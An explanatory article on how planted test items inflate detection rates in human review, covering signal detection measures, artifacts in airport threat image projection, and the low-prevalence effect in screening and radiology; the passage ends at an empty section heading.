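# Injected Test Items in Human Review and the Inflation of Detection Rates

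## What injected test items are and what a detection rate measures

An injected test item is a piece of work with a known fault that an evaluator has placed among a reviewer's ordinary work. Airports, laboratories, hospitals and software teams use such items to find out how well people catch rare faults. *Human review*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists a related method, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, among the options for keeping human review of AI decisions meaningful. The detection rate, or hit rate, is the share of planted faults that the reviewers flag. It can be much higher than the share of all faults that they catch, although managers tend to treat the two as the same.

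Suppose a team checks AI-drafted messages to customers before they go out. In one month it checks 1,000 drafts, including 50 in which an evaluator has planted an error, such as a wrong refund amount or an invented returns policy. The reviewers catch 45 of the planted errors, and their manager reports a detection rate of 90%. The team may have caught a different share of the errors that nobody planted.

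### The missing denominator

The team cannot tell from its own records what share of real faults it catches. Suppose the reviewers also flagged 30 drafts with real faults, meaning errors that the AI system made on its own. If there were 33 such drafts in the queue, the team caught 91% of them, but if there were 60, it caught half. The records would be the same in both cases, because a draft with a missed error is approved and sent like any other. Customer complaints would reveal only some of the missed errors, since some customers won't notice them.

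Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the blood test for prostate-specific antigen as a typical case. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose reading exceeds a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so they learn little about cancers among the men below it. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, this makes the test look better at finding disease than it is, because fewer of its misses are discovered. Even a study designed to measure accuracy can have this bias. In a trial of lung scans for pulmonary embolism that the radiology paper uses as an example, only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the reference test.

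Airport records are even less clear. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) examines threat image projection (TIP), software that inserts stored X-ray images of threats into images of real baggage during live screening. The software logs every hit and miss on the images it inserts. When a screener spots an actual weapon, the cabin-baggage version logs a "non-TIP alarm", the same entry it makes when a screener stops a harmless bag. The log therefore doesn't separate real detections from false alarms, and it doesn't record real misses at all.

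Planting faults avoids these problems because the evaluator knows that there were 50, so the denominator is exact. But applying the resulting detection rate to real faults assumes that reviewers catch both kinds equally often. Inflation is the size of the error in that assumption, calculated as the detection rate on injected test items minus the detection rate on real faults in ordinary work. If the message team catches 60% of real errors, its 90% detection rate on planted ones is inflated by 30 percentage points.

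Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, measured detection of both planted and naturally occurring errors, though by software rather than people. They audited automated checks that decide whether to show or withhold an AI system's answer to a question about a database. They planted 480 errors in correct answers, 60 of each of eight kinds. The checks withheld 89% of these answers overall, and between 70% and 100% for each kind of error. The same checks withheld only 43.7% of the 410 wrong answers that the model had produced unaided, so the rate for planted errors was inflated by about 45 points. Some of that gap must come from the choice of planted errors, which were of the kinds the checks were designed to catch. Another language model also judged which of the unaided answers were wrong. The 45-point gap can't be assumed to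 hold for human reviewers, but it shows that a detection rate for planted errors can be much higher than the rate for naturally occurring ones.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A reviewer's decision on any item has four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer flags the item | Reviewer passes the item |
|---|---|---|
| **The item has a fault** | Hit | Miss |
| **The item is sound** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

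The detection rate is hits divided by all faulty items, and the miss rate is the remainder. The false alarm rate is false alarms divided by all sound items. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so the manager's 90% doesn't measure how the reviewers handle sound messages. A reviewer who flags every draft without reading it scores 100%. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) similarly note in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* that a screener who always answers that a threat is present has a hit rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 100%.

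Some evaluators publish a detection rate without a false positive rate. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI review systems, the best of which caught 71. The paper states that it did not measure false positives, so readers can't tell whether that system is discerning or objects to most of what it reads.

Filling in the bottom row takes care because the evaluator has not confirmed that the other 950 drafts are sound. Suppose the reviewers flagged 60 of them, and 30 of those held real errors. Counting all 60 as false alarms would give a rate of about 6%, when the true rate is about 3%, and would penalise the reviewers for catching real errors. Hofer and Schwaninger met the same problem with non-TIP alarms and proposed that airports record real finds separately.

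### Sensitivity and criterion

Two reviewers who are equally good at telling faulty items from sound ones can have very different detection rates, because one flags items more readily. Signal detection theory separates this readiness from the ability to tell the items apart. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account. Each item provides the reviewer with some evidence that something is wrong. Faulty items produce more evidence on average, but the amounts vary enough that some sound items produce more than some faulty ones. The reviewer flags an item when the evidence passes a threshold.

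Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two spreads, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the distance of the threshold from the neutral point where the two spreads cross. Both follow from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms therefore has d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = −½ (1 − 1) = 0, with no leaning either way. A negative c means a readiness to flag, and a positive one means reluctance. (Some authors drop the minus sign, which reverses this.)

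Now keep d′ at 2 and move only the threshold.

| Reviewer | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Quick to flag | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
| Slow to flag | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 0 by convention | no finite value |

The detection rate ranges from 69% to 93% among three people who are equally good at telling a faulty item from a sound one. The formulas fail for the reviewer who flags everything, because z(100%) is infinite, and most researchers then set d′ to 0. A perfect score on a short test causes the same problem. Stanislaw and Todorov describe the usual correction, which changes only the extreme rate, so that 50 catches out of 50 become 49.5 out of 50.

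Quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the cause is usually a change in the inspectors' criterion, so remedies aimed at sharpening their perception would fail. Hofer and Schwaninger followed 333 cabin-baggage screeners for seven months and found that their rates of non-TIP alarms ranged from 0% to 19%, which they took as a sign that screeners differ in how readily they flag bags. Ranking screeners by hit rate alone therefore partly ranks them by how readily they flag.

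A low score can mislead in the same way. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7. If the model holds, the same experts with a neutral threshold would have caught around 71% of the errors but objected to 29% of the correct ratings. The checks that Venkat and Anjali audited withheld a similar share of wrong answers, 43.7%, but also withheld 35.7% of correct ones. Their d′ was about 0.2, close to guessing.

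d′ is a pure measure of sensitivity only if both spreads are normal and equally wide, and in baggage screening they probably aren't. Sterchi and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 31 professional screeners looked at 128 images, sometimes deciding as usual and sometimes under instructions to flag more freely. Under the freer instruction d′ fell, although only the instruction had changed. One possible reason is that threats vary a lot in difficulty, which widens the spread for faulty items. A modified measure allows for this:

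dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

where s is the standard deviation for sound items divided by the standard deviation for faulty ones. With s = 1 it reduces to d′. With s = 0.6 it stayed constant across the two instructions. A further experiment with 124 screeners put s at about 0.5, and Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting dₐ with that value next to d′. Message review may have a different s altogether. A modest difference in d′ between two conditions is therefore weak evidence of a difference in skill when the reviewers' threshold has moved as well.

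### Three comparisons that people confuse

"The test overstates performance" can mean several things, depending on what the speaker holds fixed.

One comparison is between injected and real faults in the same stream. The reviewers, pace and working day are the same for both, so any gap in detection comes from the items themselves. This gap is hard to measure directly for human reviewers because there is no count of the real faults they miss. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88% on projected threats at one European airport. They judged that such rates probably overestimate detection of real threats, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. They inferred this from the quality of the images and had no count of missed weapons to check it against.

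Test sessions take place under different conditions from ordinary work. In the 128-image experiment, half of the bags held a prohibited item, and the screeners knew they were taking part in a study. The live system that Hofer and Schwaninger examined in cabin screening projected one threat for every 50 bags. Even with flawless images, a score from the experiment could not substitute for a score at the checkpoint.

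The remaining comparison is whether people are better at catching real faults when test items are regularly planted in their work than when there is no testing programme. In a test plan for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Maguire and Dunn planned to evaluate whether TIP improves and maintains screeners' detection of explosive devices in checked baggage. It plausibly could. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that projected threats make a rare target more frequent and give screeners feedback that real threats are too scarce to provide.

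A programme of planted errors can improve the detection of real errors and still produce an inflated score. Suppose the message team catches 90% of planted errors, 70% of real errors during the planting, and 60% of real errors after it stops. If the organisation plants errors all year round, the inflation is 20 points, because its ordinary work includes the tests. If it tests for a month and then stops, the inflation is 30 points, because the tests had raised real detection by 10 points. In the definition of inflation, "ordinary work" must therefore mean the conditions under which the organisation will continue to work.

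### Four causes of inflation

Artifacts are visible traces of how the evaluator made a test item, such as a sudden change of tone in the middle of a message, and a reviewer can catch the trace without noticing the fault. Changed prevalence means the test raises the share of items with a fault, and people who see faults more often flag items more readily. Awareness of being tested can make reviewers more careful than usual. Unrepresentative faults differ in kind or difficulty from those that arise in real work.

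Artifacts can occur in text as well as in X-ray images. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that assist with peer review, used a language model to write contradictions into scientific papers. The paper acknowledges that unnatural wording may make these contradictions easier to recognise than genuine errors. Human raters who audited 50 of them gave lower marks for how well they flowed with the surrounding text.

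Unrepresentative faults can push the score in either direction. *Covert Testing*, a page from the US Transportation Security Administration, describes tests in which a person carries a physical test object through a live checkpoint. According to the agency, it could boast of success rates in the high 90s if it went back to the test kits used before September 2001. Its testers instead devise harder tests each time officers learn to find the current ones. The agency had an interest in explaining away poor results, but harder tests can indeed lower the score while the officers stay just as good. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) graded its planted errors from subtle to blatant, and nearly every AI system it tested caught more of the blatant ones. The strongest systems found 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors, so their overall score depends on the mix of grades in the test. In the message queue,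 if the evaluator's 50 planted errors were all single wrong digits and the AI system's own errors were mostly invented policies, the manager's 90% could well be too low.

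## How airport screening projects threat images, and how artifacts raise detection

Airport screening has the most direct evidence on artifacts, because threat image projection (TIP) software makes its test items by a fixed procedure and records every response to them. One research group measured how often the images look wrong and estimated that misaligned threats raise the detection rate by about one percentage point. The choice of bag seems to matter more, since the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower when the group excluded threats in simple bags and trays.

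### From the image library to the score

TIP needs a library of X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other threats. In the UK, the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* lists the images that operators may install on aviation screening equipment. Wang, Megherbi and Breckon cite an official circular in *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* that requires a library of at least 1,000 images and 250 threat objects in different orientations. Airports must replace at least 100 images each year, so at the minimum rate a library of 1,000 would take ten years to turn over. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 23/2008* (2008) gives two reasons for refreshing libraries: new kinds of threat appear, and screeners grow familiar with the old images. A screener who remembers a picture of a pistol can pick it out without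 the skill needed to spot an unfamiliar one.

At the checkpoint, live projection works as follows:

1. The software selects a passenger's bag at random. The 2008 regulation calls for a minimum and a maximum share of bags with projected threats.
2. It takes a threat from the library and chooses a position and an angle for it.
3. It merges the threat with the X-ray image of the bag and shows the screener the result.
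4. The screener either clears the bag or reports a threat.
5. The software immediately tells the screener about a hit or a miss.
6. It logs the response, which counts towards the screener's hit rate.

Riz à Porta and colleagues describe in their 2022 study how, at many airports under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take remedial training and can't return to screening until they pass a test in interpreting X-ray images. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) contains the published part of the current rules, but the European Commission puts sensitive measures in a separate, unpublished decision. In 2008 it had explained that people could misuse the performance requirements to get round security controls.

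The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs a similar system in the United States. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the procedure. The TSA's director at each airport must check the TIP results every month, and any officer who identifies less than a target percentage of the images, which is also secret, must attend remedial training. GAO had hoped to describe national trends from the scores for 2009 to 2014. It published no scores because airports had not reported complete data in any of those years, partly because of incompatible software and machines that could not upload results automatically.

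Because of this secrecy, outsiders can't tell how many screeners are close to the threshold. A bias of one or two points could keep a screener just below the threshold out of retraining, but would hardly matter to one far above it.

Airports may also use software that clears simple bags before a screener sees them. Because this could remove test items too, the consolidated EU regulation bars such "auto clear software" from clearing images with projected threats. However, the rule may give screeners a new clue that a bag is a test. If the software clears most simple, harmless bags, tests will make up an unusually large share of the simple bags that still reach the screener. Nobody appears to have measured whether screeners notice this.

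### Live projection and pre-combined images

With live projection, nobody checks the merged image before the screener sees it, so the person being tested may be the first to see an error, such as a bomb passing through the middle of a shoe. The advantage is that the rest of the image shows the bag on the belt. A cabin-baggage screener can look up, see a blue rucksack and find the same rucksack on the screen.

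The alternative is to combine a threat with a stored image of a bag in advance, so that staff can reject any combined image with an artifact or an implausible hiding place. But the stored bag differs from the one on the belt, so a screener who could see both would know at once that the image was a test. Riz à Porta and colleagues therefore recommend combined images only where screeners can't compare the two, which would suit a screening room away from the conveyor.

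Inspection removes only the flaws that an inspector can see. Combined images may also be easier to memorise, because the same bag always has the same threat in the same place, whereas live projection puts an old threat in a new bag each time. An airport using combined images would need to replace them often enough to prevent screeners from memorising them.

### How the software merges two X-ray images

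An X-ray image records how much of the beam gets through the bag at each point. This share is called the transmission, T. For a layer of a single material, the Beer–Lambert law gives

T = e^(−μx)

where x is the thickness of the layer and μ measures how strongly the material absorbs X-rays. When the beam crosses a bag and a threat, the exponents add, so the transmissions multiply:

T(combined) = e^(−μ₁x₁ − μ₂x₂) = T(bag) × T(threat)

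Suppose that at one pixel the bag lets through 50% of the beam, and a gun on its own lets through 40%. The merged pixel should have a transmission of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the software pasted the gun over the bag, the pixel would show 0.4, which ignores what the bag blocks. If it averaged the two images, the pixel would show 0.45, which is brighter than the gun alone, even though adding the bag can only block more of the beam. Either mistake could leave an odd patch that a screener learns to recognise.

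*Towards Automatic Threat Detection* (2020), a survey of research on X-ray security imaging, describes multiplication as a common method of projection. Rogers and colleagues (2016), in *Threat Image Projection (TIP) into X-ray images of cargo containers*, also use the multiplicative property of X-ray transmission to extract threats from existing images. If a pixel has a transmission of 0.2 with the threat and 0.5 without it, the threat's own transmission is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

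Rogers and colleagues call X-ray images only "approximately" multiplicative. A scanner's beam contains X-rays of many energies, and materials absorb some energies more than others, so a single μ is a simplification. Scattered radiation and detector noise add small errors. Baggage scanners also colour the image and sharpen its edges. To make a gun look right, the software has to account for the material and density of both the gun and whatever it overlaps, and sharpen both in the same way. Otherwise the gun could have the wrong colour, unusual edges or a pale halo.

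A projected threat can have the right brightness and colour but an implausible position, because the multiplication works wherever the software puts the gun, including places where a gun could not fit. Wang and colleagues describe projection into flat images as essentially superimposing the threat "in a random position". If a bomb overlaps the solid heel of a shoe, the software can calculate exactly how dark the overlap should be, but a real bomb could not pass through the heel. Riz à Porta and colleagues call this a placement artifact. An alignment artifact occurs when the threat lies at an odd angle to everything around it. In one of their examples, a laptop, a watch and a belt are lined up with the tray, while the bomb points in a different direction.

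Such mistakes are harder to notice in a full suitcase than in a tray. Since 0.5 × 0.4 equals 0.4 × 0.5, a flat image doesn't show which of two overlapping objects is on top. A bomb that overlaps a book in a suitcase could be above or below it, and the screener has no reason to rule out either. In a tray with one pair of shoes, far fewer arrangements could explain the image.

### How often projected threats look wrong

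Bassetti (2018), in the ethnography *Airport security contradictions*, reported that screeners recognised some projected threats because they looked artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite this as a reason for their 2022 study, which began with interviews of nine screeners. Five had noticed threats in impossible positions or at odd angles, although four mentioned this only when the interviewer asked. Few had noticed wrong colours, sizes or edges, and nobody had seen a halo. All nine said that nothing outside the image, such as a computer noise or a short delay, revealed the tests.

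Four of the nine complained about images that had no technical flaw but showed a threat where no terrorist would put it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The researchers call these unrealistic scenarios.

They then asked 51 other screeners to rate 600 images from 14 machines at one European airport. At least 12 screeners rated each image on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted an artifact as present when the average rating rounded to five or more. They had included extra images that screeners had missed in live work, and they corrected the percentages for this.

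| Problem | Threat in a bag | Threat in a tray | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement artifact | 3% | 37% | 17% |
| Alignment artifact | 6% | 25% | 15% |
| At least one of these artifacts | 7% | 45% | 24% |
| Unrealistic scenario | 3% | 56% | 26% |
| Artifact or unrealistic scenario | 8% | 65% | 34% |

Most of the problems were in trays of loose items such as shoes, jackets, wallets and keys. Among the bags, the more complex ones had fewer artifacts and fewer unrealistic scenarios. No image had an average rating of five or more for wrong colour, size, resolution, distortion or edges, and when one screener objected to one of these, the others mostly disagreed. At this airport, the merging seems to have worked well, and the visible problems came from where the software put the threats.

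The figures also separate two causes of inflation, artifacts and unrealistic scenarios. About 10% of the images (34% minus 24%) had an unrealistic scenario but neither of the artifacts. A gun on a purse is possible, so a screener who spots it has found a gun rather than a trace of the software. But the image is unrepresentative, because someone trying to get a gun on board would presumably hide it.

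Screeners at work probably notice fewer artifacts than the raters did. The raters had an hour of instruction about artifacts, no pressure to hurry, and a button that put a red frame around the threat. When they answered a broader question first, they judged only 14% of the images to look artificial overall. But raters can't report a flaw that affects them without their noticing it. Riz à Porta and colleagues add that screeners rarely see a real bomb, so they may not know when the colour of a projected one is wrong. To find out how much artifacts help, the researchers had to watch people search for the threats.

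### How much artifacts raise the detection rate

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, gave the same 600 images to 83 professional screeners who had not taken part in the rating study. Each image had two versions, one with the projected threat and one without. Each screener searched 600 images and never saw both versions of the same image. Of these, 150 (25%) contained a threat, a far higher share than in live screening. Screeners clicked on anything suspicious and marked the bag "NOT OK", or marked it "OK" if they found nothing.

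At least 20 screeners searched each image with a threat, so the researchers could calculate a miss rate for each image and compare it with the other screeners' artifact ratings.

Directly comparing images with and without artifacts would have been misleading, because artifacts occur mostly in simple images, where a threat is easy to find anyway. The researchers therefore used a path model, a set of linked regression equations based on an assumed order of causes. The first causes in the model are the difficulty of the threat, the complexity of the bag, and whether the threat is in a bag or a tray. These influence how far other items cover the threat and whether an artifact arises, and all five factors can influence the miss rate. The researchers measured each threat's difficulty using the airport's records of how often screeners had missed it across many different bags.

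In the model, alignment artifacts made threats easier to detect. Each extra point on the seven-point alignment scale lowered the miss rate by about 3 percentage points. Placement artifacts had no detectable effect. Screeners missed fewer threats in images with high placement ratings, but in the model, other features of those images explained the difference.

Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest an explanation from vision research. People pick up orientation very early, so an object at an odd angle can stand out before they know what it is. A screener can see that a bomb passes through a heel only after recognising two separate objects, and by then has probably found the bomb. The researchers propose testing this with eye tracking.

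The difference between the effects of the two kinds of artifact is somewhat uncertain. Their ratings were correlated at 0.65, so the model could separate their effects only by using images whose two ratings differed. The estimated effect on the miss rate was −0.03 standard deviations for placement (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.07) and −0.16 for alignment (−0.23 to −0.09). The two intervals overlap, so placement artifacts may also help screeners a little.

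The researchers then calculated how much alignment artifacts raise the airport's overall score. Images with such an artifact had alignment ratings that were 2.17 points higher on average than those of the other images. Multiplying this by the effect of each point gives the change in the miss rate for an affected image:

2.17 × 0.03 ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points

Almost one image in six had an alignment artifact, so the effect on the overall miss rate is about a sixth of that:

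6.5 / 6 ≈ 1.1 percentage points

Without these artifacts, the airport's detection rate on projected threats would fall from 88.3% to 87.2%. If the effect of each point were at either end of its confidence interval, the drop would be roughly 0.6 or 1.6 percentage points.

Alignment artifacts affected 25% of the images with loose items in trays and 6% of those with bags. If the effect per affected image is the same in both, then by the same arithmetic the artifacts add about 1.6 points to the detection rate for trays and 0.4 points for bags. An airport whose software often projects threats onto trays would have slightly more inflation from these artifacts.

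Riz à Porta and colleagues also argue that screeners can't be relying mainly on alignment artifacts, because only one image in six has one and screeners detect 88% of the threats. These figures do show that screeners aren't looking only for artifacts. Some screeners could still use artifacts much more than others, and the study reports only an average effect. The researchers suggest that experience could either increase or reduce the use of artifacts, since veterans might be better at spotting deviations from real images or might have stopped noticing them.

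### Simple bags and a ten-point gap

In the same experiment, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points when the researchers excluded images of low complexity. The share of images with an artifact also fell, from 24% to 6%, but removing every alignment artifact would lower the detection rate by only about 1 point, so most of the drop must come from the bags themselves.

In the path model, complexity made threats harder to find because it increased overlap. A fuller bag is more likely to have something above or below the threat, which makes the threat easier to miss. Once the model accounted for overlap, complexity had no clear effect of its own. Compared with alignment artifacts, overlap had about twice the effect on the miss rate, and the difficulty of the threat itself had about three times the effect.

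Whether the 10 points count as inflation depends on where real threats are. Riz à Porta and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that terrorists would hide a weapon in a complex bag. If they always do, and screeners find real weapons about as often as projected ones in similar bags, the TIP score is about 10 points too high. But some passengers carry prohibited items they have forgotten. A penknife in a jacket pocket may well arrive in a tray of loose items, where an easy test image could be realistic. The study had no sample of real threats, so the 10 points are an estimate only for attackers who hide weapons in complex bags.

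Both estimates have other limits. The path model is correlational because the researchers used images that the airport's software had already made and did not vary the artifacts. An experiment could test the alignment effect directly by showing the same threat in the same bag at a normal angle and at an odd one. All 600 images came from one airport and from machines that show a single view of each bag. Newer machines show several views or a three-dimensional image, and both the artifacts and their effects may differ there. The 1-point estimate is good evidence that alignment artifacts had a small effect at this airport, but other airports can't correct their own scores by subtracting it.

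As a remedy, Riz à Porta and colleagues propose projecting threats more often into bags of medium or high complexity. The software would have to measure complexity, which an existing algorithm does by estimating clutter from the fine detail in the image and opacity from the share of dark pixels. The algorithm would need calibration for each type of scanner. The researchers would still project some threats into trays, because screeners who never saw a test there might stop searching trays carefully.

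Such a change would lower screeners' scores even if they worked as well as before. An airport that adopted it would have to reconsider the threshold for remedial training, or it would retrain people because their tests had become harder. It would also have to avoid comparing scores from before and after the change.

### Claims that projected images match real ones

Developers of projection methods have reached more optimistic conclusions, but they have mostly studied whether the images look realistic rather than whether screeners detect real and projected threats equally often.

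*Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (2016), a review, reports that researchers had until then relied on experts to merge threat and harmless images by hand to train operators. Rogers and colleagues automated the merging, and their method also varies the position, size, rotation and density of the threat, how much other items obscure it, and the noise and brightness of the image. They claim in the abstract of *Threat Image Projection (TIP) into X-ray images of cargo containers* that experimental data show "no significant qualitative or quantitative difference" between real threat images and projected ones.

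This supports the multiplicative model, but the claim is about images, and the abstract mentions no comparison of how often people found the threats. A finding of "no significant difference" also depends on how many images the researchers compared, since a small sample can easily miss a real difference. The researchers mainly wanted to train software to find concealed cars and small metal threats. An image can be good enough for that and still contain an artifact that a person would recognise after seeing hundreds of similar images.

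Three-dimensional scanners make projection harder. Computed tomography (CT) builds a volume out of small cubes called voxels, and a screener can rotate the volume to view it from any side. A bomb that seems to lie behind a shoe in a flat image may be inside the shoe in the volume. According to Wang and colleagues, early attempts to extend projection to three dimensions failed because operators could recognise the tests from visible imaging flaws.

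Their own method chooses the position deliberately. The software first divides the scan into the space outside the bag, the empty space inside it, and the contents. It then looks for the three coordinates and three angles of rotation that give the lowest cost:

cost = density of the overlapped contents + λ₁ × number of dense voxels overlapped + λ₂ × height in the bag

λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the second and third terms. The first term favours empty space or soft material such as clothes, with a large penalty for any position outside the bag. The second prevents a threat from sitting mostly in an empty corner while one end passes through something solid. The third favours lower positions, so that a gun doesn't float in mid-air. The software searches for a good position by trying many candidates at once and moving each towards the best found so far. It then adds the threat's voxel values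 to those of the bag and creates the dark and white streaks that metal objects leave in a real CT scan.

Wang and colleagues describe the results as "indiscernible" from real CT volumes. To test the method, they inspected 100 randomly chosen generated volumes and classed 92 as good, 6 as medium and 2 as bad. A medium volume had a flaw that they could find only after more than two minutes of careful inspection. Few screeners have that long. In the experiment with flat images, screeners searched 600 images in an hour to an hour and a half, or less than ten seconds each. In live work, screeners would probably rarely notice the flaws in the medium volumes.

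But everyone who inspected these volumes knew they contained a projected threat, so the test supports only the narrower claim that the software rarely makes mistakes an informed person can see. Wang and colleagues did not mix the volumes with scans of real threats in real bags and ask screeners to tell the two apart, or compare detection rates.

Wang and colleagues also developed an automatic quality score, from 0 to 100, so that an airport could reject poor images before a screener saw them. They checked it on 150 volumes chosen to cover the whole range of scores. The good volumes averaged 83 and the bad ones 46, but the standard deviations were 23 and 48, so the score often failed to separate them. They concede that a cut-off strict enough to keep out the bad images would also reject some good ones.

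This method could inflate detection rates even if it left no visible artifacts. It searches for a place where the threat fits, so it tends to choose the emptiest parts of the bag. A person hiding a gun might instead wedge it among chargers and cables, a placement the method would penalize heavily. If guns in empty space are easier to find, the detection rate on these images would exceed the rate for guns that people hide.

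## How the frequency of faults changes what reviewers catch

Planted faults can inflate the detection rate even if they look exactly like real ones, because they make faults more common. When faults are rare, people miss a larger share of them, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. They have measured it mostly in people searching images, so its size in other kinds of review is less certain.

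### Experiments with rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, an artificial version of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. At the lower rate, 12 people each searched 2,000 pictures, about 20 of which contained a tool. They learned after every picture whether they were right, and they earned points for finding tools, so they had some reason to keep looking.

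In 2007 Wolfe and a larger group repeated the experiment with X-ray images of baggage. Volunteers missed 20% of the weapons when 50% of the images contained one, and 46% when only 2% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies the group tried. Neither pairing up searchers nor forcing them to slow down helped. The most effective remedy was to insert bursts of images with frequent targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the set-up as 1,000 images at 2% prevalence without feedback, interrupted by ten blocks of 40 images at 50% prevalence with feedback. People then detected targets as well in the low-prevalence stretches as in the bursts, but they also raised more false alarms.

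Professional training doesn't remove the effect. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues gave screeners five sets of bags to search. Threats were scarce in every set except the fourth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The screeners did better in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

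Only one of these studies measured the effect during ordinary work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the screening queue of a hospital practice with 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months and gave them fictitious names and records. Each case went to one radiologist, and none of the radiologists reported recognising a case as planted. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

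| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Test session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In the test session, all six readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. A hospital that relied on the session would report a detection rate of 88%, although the practice had caught 70% of the same cancers in the clinic. Artifacts and easier faults can't explain the 18-percentage-point gap, because the images were identical.

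The test session and the clinic differed in more than prevalence. In the test session, no patient would undergo needless tests after a false alarm, so the radiologists had less reason to hold back. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation, if anything, should have been higher in the clinic. They say they could not run a cleaner comparison because radiologists would notice at once if half of the patients in the clinic had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would require thousands of healthy cases. Each clinic rate is also based on only 50 readings. The study is good evidence that the test session overstated detection in this practice, but weaker evidence that prevalence alone explains the difference.

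### The ideal criterion

To make as few errors as possible, a reviewer should flag items less readily when faults are rare. This follows from the signal detection model, in which x is the evidence an item provides, measured from the neutral point, so that sound items average −d′/2 and faulty items +d′/2. If x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for both kinds of item, a faulty item is e^(d′x) times as likely as a sound one to produce evidence x.

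The reviewer also has to consider how common faults are. If a share p of all items is faulty, the odds that a particular item is faulty are

odds = [p / (1 − p)] × e^(d′x)

When a miss and a false alarm are equally costly, the reviewer makes the fewest errors by flagging every item whose odds exceed 1. Setting the odds to 1 and solving for x gives the ideal criterion:

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

For a reviewer with d′ = 2, this gives the following results.

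| Share of items with a fault | Ideal c | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 1.9 | 17% | 0.2% |

A detection rate of 17% minimises the total number of errors, even though it looks like negligence. Among 1,000 items with 20 faults, the ideal reviewer would miss about 17 faults and raise about 2 false alarms, while a reviewer with a neutral criterion would miss about 3 faults and raise about 156 false alarms.

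Few organisations would want that reviewer, because a missed bomb or tumour is much worse than a needless check. If a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, the ideal criterion becomes

c = ln[(1 − p) / (k × p)] / d′

With p = 2% and k = 10, the criterion c falls to 0.8 and the detection rate rises to 58%. With k = 49, c returns to neutral. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found in experiments that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, but that prevalence had the stronger effect when the two conflicted.

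People also shift their criterion less than the equal-cost formula implies. By the formulas for d′ and c, the radiologists' criterion was about −0.3 in the test session and 0.2 in the clinic, a shift of about 0.5. The ideal shift from 50% to 1% prevalence would have been about 3. The radiologists presumably considered misses worse than false alarms in both settings, but weighting misses more heavily by the same ratio in both would move both criteria equally and leave the ideal shift unchanged.

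*False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* (2012) offers the explanation that people may try to make equal numbers of misses and false alarms. In the example with 20 faults among 1,000 items, a reviewer with d′ = 2 would do this at c = 1.25, with 12 errors of each kind. The detection rate would then be 40%, well below the neutral reviewer's 84% but above the ideal 17%.

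### Criterion, sensitivity and stopping early

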